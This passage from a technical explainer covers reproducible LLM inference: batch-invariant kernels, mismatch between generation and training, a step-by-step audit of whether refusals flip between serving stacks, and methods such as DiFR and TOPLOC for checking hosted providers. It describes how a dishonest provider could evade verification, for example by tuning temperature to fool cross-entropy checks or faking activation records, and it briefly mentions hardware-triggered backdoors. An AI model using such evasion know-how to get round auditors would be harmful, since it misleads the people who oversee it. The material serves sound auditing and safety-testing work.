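The brackets differ, so the rounding can differ too. The paper's solution, Tree-Based Invariant Kernels (TBIK), keeps the brackets the same by using the second arrangement for any number of GPUs. One GPU adds the pairs and then their totals. With two GPUs, each adds one pair, and they then combine the totals. With four, every addition combines values from different GPUs.

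Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME'24 varied by more than four percentage points when only the number of GPUs changed. TBIK, combined with batch-invariant kernels, gave bit-identical results on one, two, four and eight GPUs. The batch-invariant kernels slow the server down, and *LLM-42* notes that tree-shaped communication between GPUs is also slower than the common ring method.

Making kernels agree is easier for a provider that never changes the number of GPUs. LMSYS reports that SGLang's deterministic mode already worked on two GPUs. This makes sense because combining results from two GPUs takes only one addition per number, and a + b always equals b + a. Larger groups needed changes to the communication kernels.

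### When training and generation use different kernels

Differences between kernels can also affect how a model learns. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually generate the answers with a fast engine such as vLLM and compute the gradients with separate training software. Both use the same weights, but their kernels differ, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token.

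In a simple version of the method, each update is

θ ← θ + μ × average of [R(a) × ∇ log π_train(a)]

Here θ stands for the weights, μ for the step size, R(a) for the reward of a sampled output a, and π_train for the probability that the training software computes. The formula is correct only if the outputs are sampled from π_train. In practice the inference engine samples them from its own probabilities, π_gen, so the model is trained on text from a slightly different model. Researchers call this off-policy training. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models.

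One correction, importance weighting, multiplies each term by π_train(a) / π_gen(a). If the engine gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the training software gives it 0.45, the token appears too often in the sample, so the correction gives it a weight of 0.9.

Thinking Machines compared three ways of training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems. It measured the mismatch using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. KL divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical.

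| Training set-up | KL divergence | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Different arithmetic, no correction | spiked late in training | collapsed partway through |
| Different arithmetic, importance weighting | about 0.001, with occasional spikes | rose smoothly |
| Identical arithmetic, no correction | 0 throughout | rose smoothly |

The uncorrected run and the run with identical arithmetic differed only in whether the two sets of probabilities matched, so the mismatch probably caused the collapse. But the essay describes only one run of each kind, and a repeat might collapse at another point or not at all. Importance weighting was enough to keep training stable in this test, so matching the kernels wasn't the only remedy. The TBIK paper reports that removing the mismatch improved the trained model and made learning faster.

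A training run can be repeatable even if the programs for generation and training do different arithmetic, because the mismatch then has the same effect every time. SGLang's developers achieved repeatability with a training framework called slime, in which two separate runs on Qwen3-8B produced identical curves. They had to make training deterministic as well as generation, for example by replacing FlashAttention-3 with version 2, whose backward pass can run without depending on thread timing.

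### Batch invariance as a test for AI-written kernels

Bao and colleagues found batch-dependent results in 19 of 83 released AI-written kernels. In October 2026, they made batch invariance a requirement alongside speed and accuracy. Their tool, BIEvolve, plugs into existing agents and runs two checks before it measures a kernel's speed.

One check searches the source code for any way the batch size could affect the number of splits or a similar setting. The other runs the kernel on one input, first alone and then in larger batches, and compares the outputs for that input bit for bit. If either check fails, the agent receives an explanation and tries again.

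Bao and colleagues tested three agents on 39 tasks each, all using Gemini 3.7 Flash on an H100. The pass rates below count only kernels whose results were correct within the usual tolerance.

| Agent | Batch-invariant, without BIEvolve | Batch-invariant, with BIEvolve | Speed-up retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-Search | 75.7% | 97.4% | 86.4% |
| Iterative Agent | 48.6% | 89.2% | 87.7% |
| Evolve Agent | 78.4% | 89.2% | 102.0% |
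| Overall | 67.6% | 91.9% | 91.8% |

The overall rates correspond to 36 failures among 111 correct kernels without the tool and 9 among 112 with it. The kernels' average speed-up over the reference implementations fell by about 8%, from 28.9 to 26.5 times.

Part of that loss may be due to chance, because agents search differently each time. Even on tasks where the original kernel was already batch-invariant, the new kernels kept only 95.7% of the speed-up. On tasks where the original kernel wasn't batch-invariant, they kept 86.0%, which is a better guide to the requirement's own effect on speed.

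Passing the two checks doesn't prove that a kernel is batch-invariant. On a set of 200 kernels, half of them with known violations, BIEvolve caught 92% of the violations and wrongly rejected 2% of the other kernels. Running the kernel in different batches caught only 55% on its own, because a kernel may change its behaviour at a batch size that nobody tried. Reading the source code caught 83%. Bao and colleagues tested only the output of individual kernels, so their results don't show how many of these violations would change a token.

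### Does a deterministic answer hide risks?

*Stochastic CHAOS* objects to deterministic inference as a goal. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and a single fixed output hides risks that repeated sampling would reveal. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time and complies 5% of the time, greedy decoding may show a refusal on every run.

This is a sound criticism of safety tests that rely on one greedy response per prompt. Larsen's results support it, since up to 4.6 times as many harmful requests got mixed labels at temperature 1.0 as under greedy decoding. But it concerns how the engine picks tokens, not how the kernels add numbers, and reproducible arithmetic works just as well with random sampling.

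SGLang's deterministic mode shows how. For each token i with logit zᵢ, the sampler computes

zᵢ + gᵢ, where gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)

and picks the token with the highest total. The uᵢ are numbers between 0 and 1 that look random but come from a fixed calculation on the seed. This procedure, known as adding Gumbel noise, selects each token with exactly the probability that the model gives it at temperature 1.

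Take a simplified choice between a refusal with a logit of 3 and compliance with a logit of 0. Compliance has a probability of 1 / (1 + e³), or about 4.7%, and greedy decoding always refuses. Suppose that one seed gives u = 0.30 for the refusal and 0.97 for compliance:

Refusal: 3 − ln(−ln 0.30) ≈ 2.81

Compliance: 0 − ln(−ln 0.97) ≈ 3.49

With this seed, the model complies. Over 100 different seeds, the chance that it complies at least once is about 99%. An evaluator who finds a compliant answer can replay it with the same seed to help trace the cause or test a fix.

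Besides the seed, the replay needs kernels that return the same logits, because a rounding difference can change which of the two totals is higher when they are almost equal. The TBIK tests combined such kernels with fixed seeds, using random sampling on different numbers of GPUs.

Ordinary kernels are a poor way to discover rare answers. Rounding in 16-bit kernels would almost never overcome a lead of 3 under greedy decoding. Running this example 1,000 times on a busy server at temperature 0 would probably produce 1,000 refusals, while sampling with 1,000 seeds would produce about 47 harmful answers.

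## Auditing a serving stack you control

An operator who runs a model on their own servers can read the logs, choose the kernels and send the same request through two stacks. This audit compares a reference stack, on which the model passed its safety tests, with the production stack that will serve the public. The easy steps come first because they rule out causes that are hard to tell apart from rounding later.

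| Step | What to record | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Log the stack | Versions, hardware, flags, model file, kernels that ran | The test did not compare the intended kernels |
| 2. Align prompts and settings | Token numbers that reach the model, decoding settings | A template fault or a hidden default |
| 3. Compare kernels on the same inputs | Size and share of the differences, error against a higher-precision result | A faulty kernel or low internal precision |
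| 4. Compare logits on the same text | Logits of the top two tokens, token flips | If tokens flip at wide margins, a fault or a change of format |
| 5. Test refusals under the served load | Both responses to each prompt, their labels, the batch | Refusals differ between the stacks |
| 6. Repeat with batch-invariant kernels | Changed texts and labels in each mode | If the changes disappear, rounding that depends on the batch |

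Before comparing two stacks, the auditor should run the reference stack twice to measure how often its answers change. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 25,282 benchmark questions. When they repeated the same command in vLLM, 1.3% of answers changed between right and wrong. Switching to transformers, switching to A100s and going from eight GPUs to one each changed 2.4 to 2.8%. Without the repeat, an auditor might attribute every change to the A100s, although rerunning the command on the original GPUs changed about half as many answers.

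### Step 1: log the stack

Pape and colleagues recommend reporting the engine and its version, the exact model file and number format, the hardware, the decoding settings, how the engine handles the prompt template, and any optimisation settings. They also suggest releasing a container or a list of fixed software versions. An audit of kernels also needs the number of GPUs, the driver and library versions, the environment variables and the largest batch the server will form. Verma points out that fixing the batch alone does not guarantee an exact replay, because scheduling, precision settings and engine versions can still change the arithmetic.

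The flags don't show which kernels ran. According to Chen, an engine typically chooses its kernel for quantised layers when it loads the model, and logs the choice only at debug level. The auditor therefore has to turn on debug logging or use a profiler that lists every kernel the GPU runs. This is worth doing at several batch sizes, since a library may switch kernels as the batch grows.

For the teacher-forced comparison, Chen stored the name of the selected kernel with each set of results. The analysis script stopped if the name was missing or if the model file, prompts or engine version did not match. This is useful because two runs that accidentally used the same kernel would agree perfectly and look like a successful audit.

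The operator should choose the production stack before seeing any safety results. Pape and colleagues warn that choosing an engine after seeing the scores could improve a particular result. If an operator tried six engines and reported the one with the lowest jailbreak rate, that rate would be partly due to luck.

### Step 2: align prompts and settings

The auditor should compare the token IDs that each engine feeds to the model, since an engine can add a token after it receives the text. If the IDs differ anywhere, later differences in logits could come from the prompt rather than the kernels.

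The next step is to set every decoding option explicitly on both stacks, including the temperature, repetition penalty, token limit and stopping rules, and to give any date in the template a fixed value. Hidden defaults caused some of the largest gaps between engines in earlier experiments.

However, the aligned settings are only for finding causes. The public will get the production template and defaults, so the refusal test in step 5 has to run with those as well. If the production engine applies a repetition penalty, a safety test without it doesn't measure the service the public will use. Running both versions also helps with diagnosis, because if refusals change under the production settings but not under the aligned ones, a setting is responsible.

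### Step 3: compare the kernels on the same inputs

For this step, the auditor records the inputs to a layer during an ordinary run and feeds exactly those inputs to both kernels. The auditor also runs a slow FP64 calculation on them as the reference. For a quantised layer, this calculation must use the quantised weights, because with the original weights the comparison would mostly measure quantisation error.

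If both kernels are close to the FP64 result, the difference between them is ordinary rounding. If one is much further away, it either has a fault or keeps too few digits internally. If both are far from the FP64 result but close to each other, they may share a fault, or the reference may have received the wrong inputs.

The test should cover the shapes the server will use. That means hundreds or thousands of rows for prefill, one row per request for decode, every common batch size and the longest context the server allows. The longest context matters because rounding errors can grow with length, as they did in vLLM's FP8 attention kernel. Lengths that don't divide evenly into tiles are also worth including, because the kernel handles the last, partly filled tile differently.

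Recorded inputs may not contain the values that cause trouble, so the auditor should add artificial ones, such as the largest numbers the format allows, sums that nearly cancel and results close to a rounding midpoint. Chen filled whole matrices with extreme INT8 values and summed as many as 32,768 products at a time. The sums exactly matched those computed with 64-bit integers.

A small test can easily miss a rare difference. If a share r of outputs differ, the chance of seeing at least one difference among n outputs is

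1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

In the layer tests, about five outputs in a million differed. Chen also tested a single row with about 2,000 outputs, as in decode, and found no differences. But at the rate seen in the layer tests, the chance of finding one was about 1%, so Chen rightly does not count the result as evidence that the kernels agree during decode. A 95% chance of finding a difference would require about 600,000 outputs, or 300 such rows.

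### Seven checks for integer kernels

Chen turned the controls from the INT8 experiment into a list of seven checks for deciding whether one kernel can replace another. K is again the number of products in each sum.

| Check | What must hold | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Same inputs | Both kernels receive identical integers and scales | The comparison involves more than the kernels |
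| No overflow | 16,256 × K is less than 2³¹ | The total may not fit in 32 bits, so it may not be exact |
| Exact conversion | No total is larger than 2²⁴ in size | FP32 may round some totals, which then need separate treatment |
| Identical totals | Both kernels get the same integer sums | A defect in the integer arithmetic |
| Power-of-two scales | The outputs match bit for bit, except for overflow and extremely small values | A defect in the steps after the sum, if the other conditions hold |
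| Real scales | The outputs are at most one bfloat16 spacing apart | One kernel may round an intermediate result too coarsely |
| Token-level risk | Logit margins predict which positions flip on the intended workload | The margin is a poor guide for this workload |

The first five checks have yes-or-no answers, while the last two depend on tolerances the auditor must choose for each workload. The overflow and conversion checks test whether the argument for exact sums applies, so a kernel can fail one without being faulty. The argument also depends on the processor. According to Intel documentation cited by Chen, some older CPU instructions add pairs of INT8 products in only 16 bits and cap any sum that is too large.

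Chen's two kernels passed, but nobody has tried the checks on a deliberately broken kernel, so we don't know how well they catch faults. They would probably miss at least one kind of fault, in which a kernel wrongly rounds each weight scale to bfloat16 before using it. The integer totals would stay correct, and the power-of-two check would pass because powers of two are exact in bfloat16. The check with real scales would almost always pass too, because the extra rounding moves an output by at most about one spacing. More tokens may flip, but they would still tend to flip where margins are small.

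The fault would still be serious, because it moves an output by about a quarter of a spacing on average, so roughly a quarter of all outputs would round to a different number. For Chen's pair, the share is five in a million. An auditor who recorded only the largest difference would miss the fault, but one who also recorded the share of differing outputs would see it immediately. The FP64 comparison then shows which kernel is at fault.

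An auditor could test the checks by putting a known fault in each of several copies of a working kernel and counting how many faults the checks catch. One copy might skip the last tile of every sum, and another might use the neighbouring column's scale. The checks could miss many of the faults. In a similar test by Bao and colleagues, running kernels in different batches missed almost half of the known violations.

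### Step 4: compare logits on the same text

This step uses teacher forcing to show how much differences inside the kernels affect the model's predictions. On each stack, the auditor records the two highest-scoring tokens and their logits at every position in the text.

Modular's *Logit comparison* lists mean absolute error, cosine distance and KL divergence as measures of how far two sets of logits differ. Mean absolute error can mislead. If a stack raised every logit by 0.5, the error would be 0.5, but no token or probability would change and KL divergence would be zero. The most direct measure for predicting flips is the change in the difference between the top two logits.

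The AWS documentation for Amazon's Trainium chips describes a routine version of this test. Developers keep a fixed set of prompts with the code, and an automatic check compares the server's output token by token with Hugging Face reference logits in FP32 and bfloat16. The gap between the two references shows how much difference to expect from ordinary 16-bit rounding on each prompt. If the production stack is much further from the FP32 reference than the bfloat16 reference is, it deserves a closer look. NVIDIA's *Add New Models* recommends testing texts of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens and repeating the tests, for example ten times.

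The auditor should then group the positions by logit margin and calculate the share of flips in each group. Rounding mostly flips tokens with small margins, so flips at wide margins suggest a fault, a hidden setting or a change of format. What counts as wide depends on the stack, since Chen's INT8 kernels flipped tokens at far wider margins than bfloat16 rounding usually does. The auditor therefore needs to measure the usual shifts between two kernels that use the same number format and have passed step 3.

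For a safety audit, the fixed text should include the model's own responses to harmful prompts. For an ordinary chat model, the margins at the first few tokens show how close the response is to opening differently. For a reasoning model, the text should also include the chain of thought, since the decision to refuse or comply may come at the end of it.

Teacher forcing usually runs the prefill kernels, but the decode kernels generate the answers users receive. In Chen's experiment, switching between prefill and decode changed more tokens than swapping the kernel did. The auditor should therefore also compare generated answers, up to and including the first token that differs. The logits are comparable up to that point because both stacks have processed the same text.

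Saving the top two logits at that token lets you tell a near tie from something worse. Verma did not record them in a test where the batch changed the text, and so could offer a near tie only as a plausible explanation.

### Step 5: test refusals under the served load

The auditor sends the same harmful prompts to both stacks and compares the responses prompt by prompt. Kadadekar recommends running this test at the batch settings used in production, with ordinary questions as controls. The test should also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a frozen program, because changing the stack can also make a model refuse too much.

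The engine may not batch eight requests together even if they are sent at once, and Kadadekar could confirm shared batches in only a minority of cases. The auditor should send requests at the rate expected in production and log which ones shared a batch.

An automatic scorer can label the responses, but people need to check the labels that changed, since most of the changed labels in Kadadekar's hand-checked sample were scoring errors. If two people label the responses separately, the auditor can measure how often they disagree. Neither person should know which stack produced which response. Kadadekar took the same precaution in one test by showing the language model that judged the responses only the prompt and the response.

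If the true flip rate is 0.16% and only 27% of changed labels reflect real flips, a test with 2,000 prompts will produce about 12 changed labels to review. But checking these labels finds only false alarms. The scorer can also miss a real flip by giving a refusal and a non-refusal the same label, so the reviewers should also read a random sample of the pairs whose text changed but whose label did not.

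### How many prompts to test

The formula from step 3 also gives the number of prompts. If a share p of prompts flip, the chance of seeing at least one flip among n prompts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| True flip rate | Prompts for a 95% chance of at least one flip |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.16% | 1,871 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If flips occur at the 0.16% rate Kadadekar estimated for small models, an auditor needs about 1,900 prompts to be reasonably sure of seeing at least one.

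The same reasoning shows what a clean result means. Suppose that an auditor tests 500 prompts and sees no flips. The highest flip rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006

If a test with 500 prompts finds no flips, the 95% upper bound on the flip rate is about 0.6% (roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts), almost four times Kadadekar's estimate of 0.16%. At a true rate of 0.16%, such a test would find no flips 45% of the time. Many safety benchmarks have only a few hundred prompts, so a clean result on one of them is weak evidence that there are no rare flips.

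These calculations treat the prompts as independent. A hundred rewordings of one jailbreak will tend to flip together, so they count as far fewer than a hundred independent prompts. Running the same prompt at six batch sizes doesn't give six independent prompts either.

### Testing the direction of the flips

An auditor who finds flips will want to know whether the production stack is less safe or merely different. Here is an invented result for 1,000 harmful prompts:

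| | Production refuses | Production complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference refuses** | 885 | 15 |
| **Reference complies** | 5 | 95 |

The reference stack complied with 100 prompts and the production stack with 110. Both stacks answered the same prompts, and 980 of these received the same label on both, so only the 20 flips contribute to the gap. If the two groups of responses had come from different prompts, the gap would have a standard error of about 14 prompts and be well within chance.

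If neither stack were safer, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of at least 15 heads in 20 tosses is

(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.021

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 heads. Doubling the result, to allow for an equally lopsided split in the other direction, gives p ≈ 0.04. This is the exact form of McNemar's test, a standard method for comparing two yes-or-no results on the same cases.

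Kübler and colleagues recommend the version without doubling, because an operator who has optimised a model mainly wants to know whether it got worse. That version is more sensitive, giving p ≈ 0.02 here, but the auditor has to choose it before seeing the results.

The test can only reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05 if there are at least six flips. Even if every flip goes towards compliance, five flips give a two-sided p-value of 0.06, while six give 0.03. At a flip rate of 0.16%, an auditor would need about 12,500 prompts to expect 20 flips. A p-value above 0.05 therefore often means that the test was too small rather than that the stacks are equally safe.

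You can't tell from the number of flips alone whether a model has got worse. When Kübler and colleagues stored Llama-3.1-8B's KV cache and computed its attention in FP8, 9.0% of answers flipped between right and wrong, and average accuracy fell by 0.79 points. By the paired test, the chance of such a large drop would be about 2 in 100,000 if the model had not got worse. With an FP8 version of the model's weights, 8.7% of answers flipped, but accuracy stayed the same.

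The auditor should report how many responses flip from refusal to compliance and how many flip the other way, because flips that leave the overall refusal rate unchanged still include new harmful answers.

If the service samples at random, one response per prompt is too noisy. The auditor can instead generate, say, 20 responses per prompt on each stack and use the share that comply as that stack's score for the prompt. Kübler and colleagues extend their method to such scores with a permutation test. A paired version repeatedly swaps the two stacks' scores at random within each prompt and counts how often the average gap is at least as large as the observed one.

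### Using borderline prompts

Most prompts never flip, but they take as long to run as the ones that do. An auditor can find flips with fewer prompts by choosing ones for which refusing and complying are about equally likely.

Kübler and colleagues found such cases in MMLU-Pro, a knowledge benchmark with 12,032 questions. They asked Llama-3.1-8B each question ten times at a temperature of 0.3 and removed those it always got right or always got wrong. Just over half of the questions remained, and these included 86% of the flips caused by one kind of quantisation and 89% of those caused by another. An auditor could do the same with harmful prompts, keeping those that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with.

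Suppose that 2% of harmful prompts are borderline, that these flip 8% of the time after a change of stack, and that no others flip. The overall flip rate is

0.02 × 0.08 = 0.0016, or 0.16%

The auditor needs 1,871 ordinary prompts for a 95% chance of seeing a flip, but only 36 borderline ones. To convert the 8% flip rate on borderline prompts into a rate in real use, the auditor would have to know what share of real requests are borderline, and an attacker can raise that share at will. In Kadadekar's tests on small models, 0.51% of labels changed on the original prompts, compared with 40% on prompts whose labels had already changed once.

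The choice of prompts can also bias the direction of the flips. If the auditor keeps only prompts that the reference stack refused, every flip must be from refusal to compliance. Eight such flips would give p ≈ 0.008 in the paired test even if the stacks were equally safe. The auditor can avoid this by choosing prompts by random sampling, without looking at whether the greedy response refused or complied.

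A separate set of ordinary prompts is still necessary, both to estimate a rate and to catch faults that borderline prompts don't reveal. Rounding affects close decisions, but a fault such as Anthropic's top-k bug can affect any decision. A test that uses only short, borderline prompts could also miss a fault that appears only in long texts or in another language.

### Step 6: find the cause with batch-invariant kernels

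If step 5 reveals real flips, the auditor can rerun the affected prompts with batch-invariant kernels. In vLLM, one environment variable, VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1, turns these on. According to vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance*, the mode is still in beta. It supports NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onwards and some AMD and Intel chips, and the page lists the models developers have tested it on.

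In both the standard and batch-invariant modes, the audit should compare a request run alone with the same request run in a full batch. Comparing one mode with the other would mix the effect of batching with the effect of changing kernels, because the batch-invariant kernels add numbers in a different order even for a single request.

| Standard kernels | Batch-invariant kernels | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
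| Text changes with the batch | Text stays the same | Rounding that depends on the batch |
| Text changes with the batch | Text still changes | A kernel the mode does not cover, a setting that varies with load, or a fault |
| Text stays the same | Text stays the same | Something other than the batch, such as the GPU, number format or template |

Even the clearest result, where the changes disappear, does not identify a particular kernel as the cause, because vLLM replaces the kernels for attention and other operations, turns off some optimisations and fixes the order in which several GPUs add their results. On some GPUs it also stops using a compiler that can fuse operations. To narrow down the cause, the auditor has to return to the standard mode and change one kernel at a time, as Chen did.

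The mode also needs to be checked on the production hardware. One of vLLM's tests requires identical greedy output with and without speculative decoding. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, a blog post by monishver11, reports that with the mode switched on, this test failed intermittently on L4 GPUs but passed on other hardware. Before relying on the mode for a diagnosis, an auditor can send the same 50 prompts alone and under load and compare the texts.

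Operators who use the slower batch-invariant kernels only for this step should still rely on the safety result from step 5.

### When to test again

A safety result applies to the stack that produced it, so the operator should repeat the audit after changing the engine, a kernel, the GPU or the number format, though some changes need more work than others.

A new number format calls for the full procedure, because it changes the model as well as the rounding. Kadadekar advises testing quantisation first, batching second and the mix of requests in a batch last. A new format can also expose faults in the engine. Kübler and colleagues found that a version of Llama-3.3-70B with 4-bit weights scored 17.7% in vLLM, while the original model scored 57.2%. When they checked some of the results by running the same file in transformers, the loss was much smaller, so they concluded that vLLM probably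 had a bug.

Changing the GPU will change many responses but may barely move average scores. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) ran a model with 1.7 billion parameters on two NVIDIA GPUs of the same generation, with the same batch-invariant server and requests. The tokens differed in about 58% of responses, but accuracy differed by at most one percentage point in any configuration, and all nine conclusions the study rechecked stayed the same.

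*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared NVIDIA's H200 with AMD's MI300X and found that overall accuracy differed by 0.24 to 0.94 points. The rate at which models made up answers differed by up to 2.58 points, but two servers with the same type of GPU differed by similar amounts. Neither study tested refusals, so an operator who changes GPUs should still repeat step 5 and compare the responses prompt by prompt.

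Security is another reason to include the hardware that will serve the public in safety tests. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) shows that a tampered model can behave differently on different hardware.

A short regression test can detect unplanned changes, such as a restart that triggers autotuning or an update that brings a new library. The operator stores the greedy responses to a few fixed prompts. After every restart, the operator sends the prompts again, one at a time and with an empty cache, and compares the tokens. Most stacks give the same output for the same input and batch, so any mismatch means something has changed.

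The test can be very small. If a new kernel flips 0.3% of tokens, roughly the rate when Verma swapped attention kernels, the chance that ten responses of 100 tokens all stay the same is

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Ten short responses would therefore reveal such a change about 95% of the time. They can't show whether the change affects refusals, so when they reveal one, the operator would still need to compare the logs from step 1 and run the safety prompts again.

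## Checking a model provider from outside

A customer, evaluator or regulator who uses a hosted model usually sees only its text. Some providers also return log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities of the top tokens) or let the user set the random seed. If the model's weights are public, the outsider can run a trusted copy and compare its outputs with the provider's. The same model often gives different answers on different hosts, and it is hard to tell whether the cause is harmless rounding or a changed model, number format or setting.

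| Approach | What the provider supplies | What the outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute each token | Text, seed and sampling method | The weights |
| Compare activations | A short record with each answer | The weights |
| Compare samples of text | Text | A trusted source of samples |
| Watch for changes | Text or log-probabilities | Earlier results from the same service |

### Recomputing each token

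As in SGLang's deterministic mode, a known seed makes random sampling repeatable because it fixes the noise that the engine adds to each logit. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use this to check a provider's text. The verifier feeds the whole answer to a trusted copy of the model, adds the same noise to each logit, and uses these totals to compute at every position

score = highest total − total of the provider's token

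Suppose the verifier's totals are 12.95 for "New", 12.90 for "Queens" and 9.95 for "Boston". If the provider sent "New", the score is 0. If it sent "Queens", the score is 0.05, which rounding could easily explain. If it sent "Boston", the score is 3, which is much harder to explain by rounding. The verifier caps very large scores and averages the rest over many tokens. Checking takes less compute than generating, because one prefill pass covers the whole answer.

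To set a threshold, the verifier first measures the scores of providers known to be honest. Karvonen and colleagues ran three models in vLLM on H200 and A100 GPUs, using one GPU or four, and pooled the results. They then introduced one error at a time. The next table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model and the hardest of the three to check. It shows the share of faulty batches that the test caught, averaged over thresholds that wrongly reject up to 1% of honest batches. (The paper reports a rescaled area under the curve, converted here into detection rates.)

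| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | FP8 KV cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 99% | 59% | 8% | 0% |
| 300 | 100% | 95% | 18% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 44% | 0% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 100% | 86% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The test needs many tokens because a slightly altered model usually produces the same token as the original. Even with the wrong seed, 85% of this model's tokens matched, since at most positions one token is far more probable than the rest.

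The wrong temperature went unnoticed because it changed the scores less than a change of GPU did. A verifier using the same hardware and software as the provider could detect it with a few thousand tokens. The averaging method also affects detection. In another test, a simulated bug made the sampler pick at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. The average score did not reveal this bug on the same model, but a version that included only the rarest, largest scores revealed it with 10,000 tokens.

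If a provider doesn't accept seeds, an auditor can still check it using cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the provider's tokens are according to the trusted copy. This takes roughly five to ten times as many tokens to detect quantisation as a check with seeds, and a dishonest provider can evade it. When Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a quantised model until its average cross-entropy matched the original's, detection fell almost to chance.

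At temperature 0 no seed is necessary, so anyone with the weights can test a public service. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's score was close to the bfloat16 reference, and Silicon Flow's matched the FP8 format it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra scored higher, but at least two of them used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score therefore shows that a service differs from the reference, but its model may be no worse. A low score can also mislead, because a dishonest host could run the proper model only for requests at temperature 0.

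### Choosing a threshold

The same experiments show why no single threshold works for every provider. This example uses a simpler measure, the share of tokens that differ from the verifier's. The model is again Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the verifier runs vLLM on one H200.

| Provider's set-up | Tokens that differ | Limit of 1% | Limit of 3.5% | Limit of 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, same set-up as the verifier | 0.1% | pass | pass | pass |
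| Honest, A100 | 3% | reject | pass | pass |
| FP8 KV cache, H200 | 4% | reject | reject | pass |
| Honest, transformers on H200 | 5% | reject | reject | pass |
| 4-bit weights, H200 | 7% | reject | reject | reject |

A limit of 1% catches both altered models but rejects an honest provider for using A100s. A limit of 6% accepts every honest provider, along with one that has quantised its KV cache. The limit of 3.5% separates the A100 from the FP8 cache, but only in a large sample. With 1,000 tokens, the standard error for the A100 is

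√(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0054

or about half a percentage point, the same as the distance to the limit. If tokens are independent, the test would reject the honest A100 provider about 18% of the time and pass the FP8 cache about 21% of the time. With 10,000 tokens, both error rates fall below 1%.

Checking more tokens can't help with the transformers library, which differs from the verifier more than the FP8 cache does. Looking at the size of the gaps doesn't make the honest A100 easy to separate from the FP8 cache either, because the largest 0.1% of scores started at 4.02 for the A100 and 1.80 for the FP8 cache.

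Karvonen and colleagues left transformers out of their main pool because they considered its differences too large to accept. They argue that the user has to decide which differences count as harmless. That decision was easier for the two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, because about 99% of their tokens matched on every honest set-up, including transformers, compared with 97% for an FP8 cache. It is unclear whether the larger model varies more because it is a mixture of experts or because of how the engines implement it.

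Pooling also hides differences in false-alarm rates between set-ups. Suppose four honest set-ups each supply a quarter of the pool, and the verifier allows a false-alarm rate of 1% across the pool. If all the false alarms come from the set-up that uses only A100s, providers with that set-up face a rate of 4%.

### Records of internal activations

Output tokens give little information about the computation that produced them, because different logits often lead to the same token. A provider that cooperates can send a short record of the model's activations with each answer. The verifier then runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model and compares the activations.

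*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest activations in the last layer once every 32 tokens. It uses large values because rounding affects small ones more, especially where positive and negative terms nearly cancel. It stores them as a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, which takes 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token. The verifier counts how many of the values have a different exponent and, where the exponents agree, measures how far the fractions differ.

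| Comparison in bfloat16 | Values with a different exponent, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Honest, different GPU types or numbers of GPUs | at most 20 |
| Honest, same or different attention kernels | at most 28 |
| Limit for passing | 38 |
| Hidden instruction added to the prompt | at least 67 |
| Different model | at least 125 |

In one of the two comparisons that reached 28, the provider and the verifier used the same attention kernel, but the provider's record came from decode and the verifier's from prefill.

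Ong and colleagues report no false positives or negatives, but they chose the limits after looking at error statistics from the same experiments, so a new GPU or engine could produce more errors. The gap between honest and altered runs is widest for large changes. It was small between FP8 and bfloat16, and they suggest that telling these two formats apart may require matching hardware and attention kernels.

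Activation-DiFR, the second method from Karvonen and colleagues, is more sensitive. The provider and the verifier multiply their activations by the same random matrix, which compresses thousands of numbers into a few while roughly preserving distances. The verifier then measures the distance between the two compressed sets. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect about 97% of batches with 4-bit weights at false-alarm rates up to 1%, and sixteen were enough to detect nearly all batches with an FP8 cache.

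These records can be much smaller when both sides use the same hardware. To detect the FP8 cache almost perfectly (an AUC of at least 0.999), Activation-DiFR needed 0.28 bytes per token when both sides used H200s and 7.25 bytes when the provider used A100s. TOPLOC needed 0.56 and 32 bytes, respectively.

Neither kind of record shows how the provider chose the tokens. A provider could write the answer with a small model and then run the text once through the advertised model to obtain valid activations. This would save money because a single prefill pass over finished text is several times cheaper than generating the text with the advertised model, although Karvonen and colleagues argue that faking a record would cost as much as running the proper model. Checking the tokens as well, with a shared seed, would detect this substitution.

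*INTELLECT-2* describes a practical use of TOPLOC in a 2025 project where computers outside the developers' control generated text for training a reasoning model. Validators checked a random selection of the answers, rewarding valid batches and penalising invalid ones. Nobody knew in advance which answers the validators would check, so cheating on any of them was risky.

### Comparing samples of text

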